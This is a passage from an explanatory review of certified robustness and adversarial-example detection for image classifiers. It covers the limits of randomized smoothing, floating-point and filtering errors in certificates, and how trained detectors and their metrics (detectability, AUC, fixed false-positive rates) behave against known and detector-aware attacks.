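Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. The ℓp norm is the *p*-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power *p*. It equals the straight-line distance at *p* = 2 and approaches the largest single change as *p* grows.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for all *p* above 2. They assume that the noise in each pixel value is an independent draw from the same symmetric distribution, with mean 0, standard deviation σ and no gaps in its range. They also require the certificate to hold for every base classifier with the observed vote shares $p_A \ge 1/2$ and $p_B$. The largest certifiable radius is then at most

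$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values. It returns the top class when the noise raises the sum by less than *s*₁, and the runner-up when the noise raises it by more than *s*₂. Independent draws mostly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√*d*, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are of the same order. An adversary who adds *a* to every pixel value shifts the sum by *ad*, with no cancelling. The label changes once *ad* passes the midpoint of *s*₁ and *s*₂, which requires an *a* of order σ/√*d*. This perturbation has an ℓp norm of *a* times *d*^(1/*p*), which gives the power of *d* in the bound. The other factors come from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean.

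At *p* = 2 the exponent of *d* is zero, so the ℓ2 radius need not shrink as images get larger. For ℓ∞ the bound falls as 1/√*d*, the same rate as in the conversion from ℓ2. For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5 and votes split 99 to 1, Gaussian noise certifies 0.76 grey levels per channel value, and no noise covered by the theorem can certify more than 2.3.

Some natural alternatives are much worse. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise, which moves each value by a random amount between fixed limits, gives an ℓ∞ radius below 2√3σ/*d*, even though it looks well suited to ℓ∞. In the same example, that upper limit is about 0.003 grey levels.

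*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independent noise and considers any distribution that protects every base classifier wherever the top class leads by more than a fixed margin. The distribution of such noise must stay nearly the same after any shift the adversary can make. For ℓ∞, the paper proves that the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixel values must then grow in proportion to *d*. Certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √*d* is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do for all classifiers at once.

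### What more information about the network can recover

Both results depend on requiring the certificate to hold for every base classifier. A certificate based only on vote shares has to allow for a network that just adds up pixel values, even though a trained image classifier works quite differently. More measurements of *f* can rule out such networks.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second sample restricted to short noise vectors. Suppose *f* returns the top class on 99% of the ordinary noisy copies and on all the copies in the second sample. For an image with many values, the worst-case linear classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof would also misclassify about 1% of the second sample. The second sample therefore rules out that classifier, and the certified radius can be larger.

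How much larger depends on the network. The theorem applies to a base classifier that makes no mistakes on noise shorter than some length, provided a fixed share of Gaussian noise is shorter than that. If *d* is large enough and the noise is drawn from a variant of the Gaussian that favours shorter vectors, the method certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√*d*. Dividing by √*d* gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as the picture gets larger. At σ = 0.5, that is 2.55 grey levels.

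The certificate is computed from the two measured vote shares and remains valid when *f* does not meet this condition. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet network may meet it for a significant portion of pictures. With 100,000 noisy copies, their method certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

With two classes, a second sample drawn from exactly the region where *f* returns one of them would reveal the smoothed classifier's true radius, but nobody can describe that region for a real network. Earlier methods used the size of a gradient as extra information, but the gains were small and required many samples.

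### Lost accuracy and the classes that lose most

Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, trace part of the loss to training on noisy images. They prove that above a certain noise level, which depends on the training images, a network can no longer fit some sets of labels that it could fit without noise. The correct labels may be one of these sets, so the researchers offer this limit as one possible reason for the drop in accuracy.

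Smoothing also changes the shape of each class's region. At a point on a flat boundary between two classes, half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so the boundary does not move. If the boundary curves around one class, fewer than half of the copies fall inside that class's region, and *g* assigns the point to the other class. The enclosed region shrinks as σ grows and can vanish, as the interval did in Cohen and colleagues' one-pixel example. With two classes, a ball-shaped region vanishes when its radius is below about σ√*d*, which is 97 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

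Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that such shrinking occurs and measure its uneven effect on CIFAR-10. The base classifiers in the table were trained with noise as strong as the smoothing noise.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius of correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
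| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 |

At σ = 1.00, one of these classifiers labelled 68% of the ships correctly but only 22% of the cats. The last column keeps rising because it leaves out the pictures the classifier gets wrong.

Smoothing can make accuracy uneven across classes even in networks trained without noise. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such networks on ImageNet, the median class's accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.50 it was zero, while the best class still reached 56%.

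Certified accuracy also varies between classes. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) retested Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, its certified accuracy was 41.4% overall and 14% in the worst class. At radius 1.0, it was 23.4% overall and 2% in the worst class.

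To narrow the gap, they fine-tuned the networks with an extra penalty on the class confusions that contribute most to the worst-class error. The largest gain was for a different classifier, trained with both noise and adversarial perturbations. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12, its worst class rose from 26% to 38% with no loss overall. Each class had only 50 test pictures, so this gain is six pictures, and many of the others are one or two. The consistent direction of the results is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

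Certified accuracy also does not account for abstentions that an attacker can cause. A perturbation too small to change *g*'s label may still make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

A norm compares two pictures value by value, so the distance between them can be large even when they look almost the same. In an ImageNet-sized picture whose left half is black and right half white, moving the edge one pixel sideways changes one column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, by 1 each. The ℓ2 distance is √672 ≈ 25.9. A slight blur that replaces each value with the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours changes two columns by a third, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. Both distances are far larger than any certified radius in the ImageNet tables.

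Cullen and colleagues give rotations and shifts as examples of attacks that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover. Jin and colleagues list several methods that directly certify geometric and other meaning-preserving transformations. One approach adds the noise to the angle of rotation instead of the pixel values, which certifies a range of angles. That certificate does not cover pixel perturbations, which an attacker may combine with a rotation.

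### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes that pixel values and noise are exact numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can make a certificate false.

The simplest example uses an input with one pixel. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input and then adds it back. It returns 1 if the result exactly equals the original input and 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic it would always return 1, but rounding makes it return 0 for some inputs. It almost always returns 1 for inputs that the computer produced by adding noise to 210/255.

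At σ = 0.5, essentially all of the 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed, and a simple confidence bound gave a certified radius of 1.26 (the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 1.9). But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 a different label, even though it is only 0.82 away.

The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built classifiers with a certified radius of 3.81 on a chosen CIFAR-10 image, yet raising 512 randomly chosen values by one grey level, an ℓ2 change of less than 0.09, changes the label. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to obtain excellent certificates on a test set it knew in advance.

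The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring pictures. After rounding, the copies of two nearby pictures may share almost no exact values, so the votes around one carry little information about the other. Drawing each noisy pixel value directly as a whole grey level, using random integers and precisely computed probabilities, fixes this. The rounding then leaves no trace of the original picture.

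On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the corrected method's certified accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method's at every radius and noise level tested, so published results for ordinary networks are probably unaffected. The standard method took 9.82 seconds per image. The corrected method took 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for all images and 31.7 seconds when it did not. Someone who must rely on a supplier's certificates still has good reason to insist on the corrected method.

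### Valid ranges and discarded copies

Clipping noisy copies to the valid range, from 0 to 1, leaves the certificate intact. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies what happens if the program instead discards unsuitable copies and counts votes only among the rest. The top class's share is then the number of kept copies that get its label divided by the total number kept. The smoothing theorem limits how quickly the numerator can change as the picture changes, but the denominator changes too.

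Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula still holds when the shares are calculated among only the kept copies, if the set of acceptable pictures is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Pictures with all values between 0 and 1 form a convex set, so the formula works for a valid range.

Discarding every noisy picture that has an out-of-range value would be impractical. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.25, only about one noisy copy in 10⁶² has all 3,072 values in range. Redrawing each value separately until it is in range gives the same distribution and is quick.

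The usual radius formula can fail when the set of noisy values the program keeps is not convex, which often happens if it keeps only the copies that *f* labels with high confidence. Suppose a picture is a single number *x*, the noise has σ = 1, and the filter keeps noisy values below −1, which *f* labels "negative", and above 1, which *f* labels "positive". At *x* = −0.1, 57.6% of the kept copies are labeled "negative", and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. The certificate is false because the vote is tied at *x* = 0, by symmetry, and that point is 0.1 away.

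A simple correction is to count the discarded copies in the total. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of all noisy copies that are kept and labelled with the top class and the runner-up, a valid radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s_B)\Big)$$

In the example, the shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and the radius is exactly 0.1.

Khilji and colleagues found the error in the released image code of AuditVotes, a 2026 defence that keeps only confident votes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the invalid formula gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.1%. The corrected formula gave 32.0%, and ordinary smoothing without the confidence filter gave 39.2%. They also attacked 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, and confirmed a label change inside the supposedly certified radius for 12 of them.

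Another correction uses the Rényi-divergence bound that Li and colleagues introduced in 2018. It can certify more when the kept copies are provably no more spread out in any direction than the original noise. With a filter designed to meet this condition, it certified 381 of the 2,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, at radius 0.5. At the same radius, counting the discarded copies certified none, and ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 529.

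## A detector network trained on known attacks

A detector tries to determine whether an incoming image has already been perturbed, which a certified radius does not show. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small second network to an image classifier and trained it to recognise the output of known attacks. Their scores are too old to show how well current detectors perform, but the approach is still in use. In *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far also train a detector on the intermediate features of a frozen classifier.

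### Building the detector

The construction has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean pictures in the usual way.
2. Run one attack on every training picture, which gives one perturbed copy of each. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1.
3. Freeze the classifier's weights.
4. Attach a small network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers and train it to separate the two sets.

The detector's input is the list of numbers that the chosen layer computes from the picture, not the picture itself. Its output *p* is a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the picture is perturbed. For *N* training pictures $x_i$ with perturbed copies $x_i'$, training minimises the cross-entropy

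$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)+\log p(x_i')\Big]$$

A perturbed copy adds 0.11 to the sum in this loss if the detector assigns it *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 if the detector assigns it *p* = 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily.

Because the weights are frozen, the classifier gives the same labels as before, and the only loss on clean pictures comes from false alarms. Freezing also keeps the training set valid, since the attack computed the perturbed copies from those weights. However, the detector works only with that classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to transfer a detector to a replacement network, whose intermediate features are different.

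Metzen and colleagues used five attacks. The fast attack is the one-step fast gradient sign method. The iterative ℓ∞ attack repeats that step ten times, moving each pixel value by at most one grey level per step and clipping the total change to a limit. The iterative ℓ2 attack is projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 limit, the method that Cohen and colleagues used against their smoothed classifier. The other two are versions of DeepFool, one for each norm. DeepFool treats the nearby class boundaries as flat and steps to the nearest one, repeating only until the label changes, so its perturbations tend to be close to the smallest that work.

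### Detectability

To score a detector, Metzen and colleagues made one perturbed copy of every test picture and mixed the copies with the originals. Detectability is the share of this doubled set that the detector labels correctly. The two halves are equal in size, so

$$\text{detectability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{detection rate} + 1 - \text{false-positive rate}\big)$$

and guessing scores 0.5. A detectability of 0.90 could mean that the detector flags 90% of the perturbed pictures and 10% of the clean ones. It could equally mean 80% and none, or all of them and 20%. Anyone who has to handle the false alarms needs to know which, and for that reason papers such as *Learning to Verify* (2026) report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%.

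The doubled set also includes perturbed copies that the classifier still labels correctly. If an attack cuts the classifier's accuracy to 30%, these make up 30% of the perturbed copies, and flagging them still counts toward detectability. Detectability therefore does not measure how often an attack both causes an error and escapes detection.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.3% of the clean test pictures correctly. Metzen and colleagues trained each detector on 45,000 pictures and their perturbed copies, and kept 5,000 others to choose between versions of the network. The ℓ∞ attacks could change each value by 1 to 4 grey levels. The ℓ2 attacks limited the ℓ2 size of the whole perturbation to 20, 40, 60 or 80 grey levels, a PSNR of about 57 to 45 dB. An ℓ2 size of 20 changes each value by about a third of a grey level if the perturbation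 is spread evenly.

Detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. With 10,000 test pictures and 10,000 copies, sampling error is about half a percentage point. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, quote Metzen and colleagues' scores for the iterative ℓ∞ attack as 95% at a size of 2 grey levels and 96% at 4.

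For an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, a higher perturbation limit made the classifier fail on more pictures but also made the perturbations easier to detect. This trade-off was worst for the fast attack and best for DeepFool. The ℓ2 attacks were slightly harder to detect than the ℓ∞ versions.

The best place to attach the detector depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best for the fast and iterative attacks, and a later layer for DeepFool. At the middle layer, the network has computed fairly abstract features but still has the picture's full resolution.

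Metzen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why a small network can detect changes that no person can see. Natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and a class boundary may run close to the sheet and nearly parallel to it. An adversarial perturbation then pushes the image off the sheet, towards the nearby boundary. The detector only has to recognise images displaced in one of these directions, not every unusual image.

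The explanation works only if an attack picks its directions consistently. Many different perturbations can cause the same error, and an attack that chose among them at random would leave less of a pattern to learn. Metzen and colleagues proposed adding randomness to attacks to make them harder to detect. The high scores are evidence that these five attacks chose directions consistently, not that all perturbations of the same size are detectable.

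### Ten classes of ImageNet

To test larger pictures and a different kind of network, Metzen and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random. They used a VGG16 classifier pretrained on all 1,000 classes, restricted it to these ten, and trained the detector on 10,000 pictures. The ℓ∞ attacks could change each value by at most 2, 4 or 6 grey levels, and the iterative ℓ2 attack could make a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 400, 800 or 1,200.

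Detectability was at least 85% in every case except the iterative ℓ2 attack at size 400, where the detector did no better than guessing. Those perturbations were still detectable, since a detector trained on the same attack at size 1,200 scored 78% on the size-400 pictures. Training on the fainter perturbations alone did not uncover the pattern that training on the larger ones did. Low detectability can therefore mean either that a perturbation leaves little trace or that no one has trained a good enough detector.

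The test set had only 500 pictures, which gives 1,000 judgements. If *D* is the measured detectability and the judgements are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D(1-D)}{1000}}$$

This margin is 2.2 percentage points at *D* = 0.85 and 3.1 points at *D* = 0.5. The judgements come in pairs from the same picture, so they are not fully independent. If the detector were always right or always wrong on both members of a pair, the margin at 0.85 would rise to 3.1 points. Differences of two or three points between detectors therefore mean little. The margin also excludes variation between training runs, which the failure at size 400 suggests can be much larger.

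### Attacks that the detector was not trained on

On the same ten classes, Metzen and colleagues tested each detector on all five attacks. Each row of the table is one detector.

| Trained on | Fast | Iterative ℓ∞ | Iterative ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative ℓ2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
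| DeepFool ℓ2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

When the training and test attacks match, every score is between 0.85 and 0.91. The detector trained on the fast attack scores 0.89 on that attack but only 0.61 on ℓ2 DeepFool.

The drop in score from 0.89 to 0.61 corresponds to a fall of 56 percentage points in the detection rate. Every column uses the same clean pictures, so a detector's false-positive rate is constant along its row and only its detection rate can change. By the formula for detectability, the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 78 points at a score of 0.89 and by 22 points at 0.61. Since the detection rate cannot have been above 100% on the fast attack, it was between 22% and 44% on DeepFool, which means a detector with a published score of 0.89 would have missed more than half of the DeepFool pictures.

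An attacker can choose the attack, so the lowest score in each row is more informative than the score on the attack used for training. By that measure, the two DeepFool detectors were the best, with a minimum of 0.81, although they scored about the same as the others when each detector was tested on the attack it was trained on.

On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attacks did relatively well on DeepFool, so DeepFool is not always the best attack to train on. The two iterative attacks also transferred well to each other on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the detector trained on the ℓ2 version scored only 0.61 on the ℓ∞ version. The experiments differ in classifier, detector design and perturbation size, and they don't isolate the cause of the different results. In each, transfer works better in one direction than in the other,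 usually from attacks that are hard to detect to attacks that are easy to detect.

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, compared the detector network with a detector of their own on CIFAR-10. Their detector first reduces a late layer's activity to a code that records only whether each unit is above a threshold. The two detectors scored similarly on the attack used in training, but when Lu and colleagues trained them on an ℓ∞ attack and tested them on others, the detector network's score fell more. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their finding agrees with Metzen and colleagues' table.

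Detectors still transfer weakly to attacks they were not trained on. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 97.8% or more on the attack used in training and as low as 86.2% on others. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), two of the comparison detectors score between 45% and 60% on unseen attacks.

### Training on small perturbations and testing on large ones

On both datasets, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones from the same attack, but detectors trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar trained detector that failed on perturbation sizes other than the one used in training, especially smaller ones.

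Sterneck and colleagues explain the asymmetry by where training places the detector's threshold, which has to separate the clean images from the perturbed ones in the training set. When the training perturbations are strong, the threshold can be far from the clean images, so weakly perturbed images fall on the clean side. Training on weak perturbations forces the threshold closer to the clean images, and strongly perturbed images are then even further past it.

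A made-up example with a single score shows the size of the effect. Suppose clean pictures have scores spread in a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, a perturbation of size *a* shifts the score by *a*, and training puts the threshold halfway, at *a*/2. The detectability is then:

| Size used in training | Tested on size 2 | Tested on size 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

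The detector trained on perturbations of size 8 has almost no false positives, but it flags only 2% of the size-2 perturbations. The detector trained on size 2 flags nearly all of the large perturbations, but with its threshold of 1 it also flags 16% of the clean pictures.

In this example the score is fine and only the threshold is wrong. Sterneck and colleagues found a real case of this. They measured detectors by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on the fast attack had an AUC of 0.999 on a weak iterative attack, but its accuracy was only 0.504 because nearly all the perturbed pictures scored below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would have raised the accuracy above 99%.

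Moving the threshold does not always help. When Sterneck and colleagues trained a detector on an iterative attack with a limit of 8.0 and tested it at 0.125, the AUC was 0.5, so the scores did not separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. A detector trained at the smaller limit had an AUC of 1.0 at both limits. They therefore recommend training on weak attacks.

Their results at the larger limit are less impressive than they seem. An attack limited to 0.125 cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.21%. A change of an eighth of a grey level could hardly do that, so the limits are probably on a scale close to 0 to 1, and a limit of 8.0 would exceed the whole range from black to white. Their comparison with Metzen and colleagues, in which they report 99.8% against the older scores of 95% and 96%, is also doubtful because "size 2" may mean two grey levels in one paper and something far larger in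 the other.

### An attack on both networks

In all of these tests, the attack used the classifier's gradients and ignored the detector. Metzen and colleagues also built a detector-aware attack, which they call a dynamic adversary. It adds the detector's gradient to each step of the iterative ℓ∞ attack:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big\{x_n + \alpha\big[(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{cls}}) + \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{det}})\big]\Big\}$$

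Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the answer "perturbed". Raising both losses pushes the classifier towards an error and the detector towards the answer "clean". The weight κ (σ in the paper), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two aims, and the step size α is 0.25 grey levels. Clip keeps every value within one grey level of the original.

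The researchers tested values of κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. At κ = 1, the attack targets only the detector and can evade it by leaving the image unchanged, so they counted only perturbed images that the classifier got wrong.

At κ = 0.3 and 0.4, the ordinary detector scored close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. With κ = 0.4, a pixel value moves by 0.25 grey levels when the classifier's and detector's gradients agree and by 0.05 when they conflict, always in the direction that hurts the classifier. Taking smaller steps where the gradients conflicted was enough to evade the detector.

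Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector against this attack. They computed new perturbed copies for each batch of training pictures, rather than in advance, so the perturbations changed as the detector changed. They perturbed each picture with probability 0.5 and drew κ at random. Training stabilized without special tuning, although fixing new weaknesses in the detector could have kept reintroducing old ones. The retrained detector scored above 70% at every κ.

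A score of 70% is much better than chance, but it makes for a weak defence. If the detector had the same error rate on both groups, it would miss three in ten successful attacks and reject three in ten clean pictures. The score may also overstate the detector's ability. If the test dropped the failed attacks but kept all the clean pictures, the groups were unequal. With 70 successful attacks per 100 clean pictures, a detector that flagged nothing would score 59%.

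The test of the retrained detector also used the same attack procedure as its training. Metzen and colleagues suggest that retraining may shrink the regions that fool both networks, or make them more irregular and so harder for a gradient-following attack to find. If retraining mainly makes them more irregular, the regions still exist, and a different search could find them.

Sterneck and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which the attacker perturbs the picture and then changes the intermediate values that the detector receives. Someone who can only upload a picture cannot do this. Against weak attacks of this kind, the AUC of their ordinary detector fell to 0.005 or less, so it almost always rated perturbed pictures as cleaner than clean ones. Retraining the detector on such attacks brought the AUC back to at least 0.999. As in the 2017 test, the retraining and the test used the same attack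 procedure.

Lu and colleagues found that the 2017 detector network and its classifier were easy to attack together, which they attributed to the detector's well-behaved gradients. Their own detector gives an attacker almost no gradient to follow, a case of gradient masking. Sterneck and colleagues cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded several other early detectors with an attack designed for each.

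## Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate in 2026

Metzen and colleagues' detectability combines the detection rate and the false-positive rate into one score. Several 2026 papers separate them by first setting the detector's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of clean images, such as 5%, and then measuring the share of perturbed images it flags.

### Setting the threshold on clean pictures

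In *Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and also outputs a probability for every class. A picture's anomaly score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

where ŷ is the class that the classifier predicts and π(ŷ | *x*) is the verifier's probability for that class. If the classifier answers "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

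The verifier trains on clean pictures and on perturbed ones that fool the classifier, and it learns to give both their original labels. During training, activation signatures make the perturbed pictures harder to recognise by making their activations in the classifier more like those of real members of the wrong class. A class's signature is the set of at most 256 numbers from the classifier's late layers that best separate real members of the class from perturbed pictures that the classifier wrongly puts there. The finished detector does not use the signatures.

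To set the threshold, the researchers hold back 15% of the training pictures, which on CIFAR-10 is 7,500. Neither network trains on these. A network is usually more confident about pictures it has trained on, so thresholds based on those would be too low and would reject too many new pictures. For each class *c*, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of held-back pictures that the classifier puts in *c*:

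$$\tau_c = \text{Quantile}_{0.95}\big(A(z) : \hat{y}(z) = c\big)$$

Separate thresholds stop the detector from rejecting far more pictures in classes that are difficult for the verifier. On new clean pictures, the false-positive rate was 5.55% for CIFAR-10, 5.13% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 5.32% for STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes).

### What the area under the ROC curve hides

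The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) recommends it for judging the trade-off between the two. Many papers reduce it to the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 D(u)\,du$$

Here *D*(*u*) is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of *u*. The AUC, as in Sterneck and colleagues' tests, is the probability that a perturbed image gets a higher score than a clean one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

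The AUC gives every false-positive rate the same weight, including rates of 50% or 90% that nobody would accept. False-positive rates from 0 to 5% account for a twentieth of the area, so a detector that catches nothing at those rates can still have an AUC of 0.95. The following made-up detectors all have an AUC of 0.80.

| How the scores are spread | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
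| 60% of perturbed pictures score above every clean one, and the rest are mixed evenly with the clean ones | 62% |
| Clean and perturbed scores form two equal bell curves, 1.19 standard deviations apart | 32% |
| 20% of clean pictures score above every perturbed one, and the rest score below | 0% |

*Learning to Verify* reports a detector with an AUC of 0.72 against an ℓ2 attack on SVHN. At a false-positive rate of 5%, however, it caught only 2.4% of the perturbed images, about half as many as flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught.

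Some researchers therefore report points on the ROC curve as well as the AUC. *NeuroTrace* (2026) gives the detection rate at 1% false positives and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. That false-positive rate can be high even when the AUC looks excellent. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for models that link images with text. One detector had an AUC of 0.94 on ImageNet images, but it had to flag 20% of the clean images to catch 95% of the perturbed ones.

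### Results against informed attackers

Every test attack in *Learning to Verify* was detector-aware, so the paper has no results for attackers who ignore the detector. The table gives averages over three training runs. The ℓ∞ rows are for projected gradient descent with a limit of 8 grey levels per value, and the verifier trained on this kind of attack. The ℓ2 attack had a limit of 3.0 and was not used in training.

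| Dataset and attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% | Missed with the calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 0.81 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, ℓ∞ | 0.80 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10, ℓ2 | 0.88 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

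The last two columns do not add up to 100% because the calibrated thresholds differ between classes and flag slightly more than 5% of clean pictures.

Without a detector, at least 96% of the attacks in these tests succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 57% of the successful attacks and wrongly rejected about one clean picture in 18. This is a modest defence, but the four simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested did much worse. Those detectors used measures such as the classifier's own confidence, and each missed between 97% and 100% of the perturbed pictures in a separate attack aimed at it.

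The improvement came from training the verifier on detector-aware attacks. In one CIFAR-10 run, omitting this training lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.01, so nearly every perturbed image scored as cleaner than nearly every clean one. The signatures did not improve detection. A version without them missed 51.1% of the ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.2% for the full method, and had a higher AUC on SVHN. The signatures made the verifier's own labels more accurate on clean images, but it is unclear how much a user gains from this, because the classifier supplies the final label and calibration fixes the false-positive rate.

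The ℓ2 results vary so much partly because the same ℓ2 limit is less restrictive for small images than for large ones. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ limit allows (at most 1.74 in ℓ2), and many larger ones. STL-10 images are 96×96 pixels, so changing every value by 8 grey levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 5.2. The ℓ2 attacker there was limited to smaller perturbations than those allowed in training, which may be why detection was best on STL-10.

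### When the clean pictures change

A threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only if future clean images resemble the ones used to set it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests this. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder inside a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and replies in text. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild the VLM's internal activity from a few active features, in this case 64 out of 32,768.

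SAEgis uses the 256 features that respond most strongly to 100 attacked images compared with 800 clean ones. It counts how many of these features are active in each part of a new image and averages the counts. The main version also averages across three layers of the model. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the counts for another 100 clean images, for a target false-positive rate of 2%.

Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures. The paper reports the detection rate *D* and the precision *P*, which is the share of flagged pictures that were attacked. Because the two groups are the same size, the false-positive rate is *D*(1/*P* − 1). For the three-layer version, this gives the following ranges.

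| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of picture, same attack | 91–100% | 0–5% |
| Different kind of picture | 90–100% | 1–22% |
| Different attack | 90–99% | 0–2% |

The detection rate stayed high throughout, but a threshold calibrated on one kind of image could produce many false positives on another. When its features and threshold came from medical images, SAEgis caught all 100 attacked photographs in one test but also flagged 22 of the 100 clean ones. A simpler detector that compared the model's raw activations flagged every clean photograph in two such tests.

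Combining layers mattered most when features were chosen on an older attack and tested on a newer one. In one dataset, a detector using a single late layer caught 35% of the attacked photographs, one using an early layer caught 91%, and the three-layer version caught 99%.

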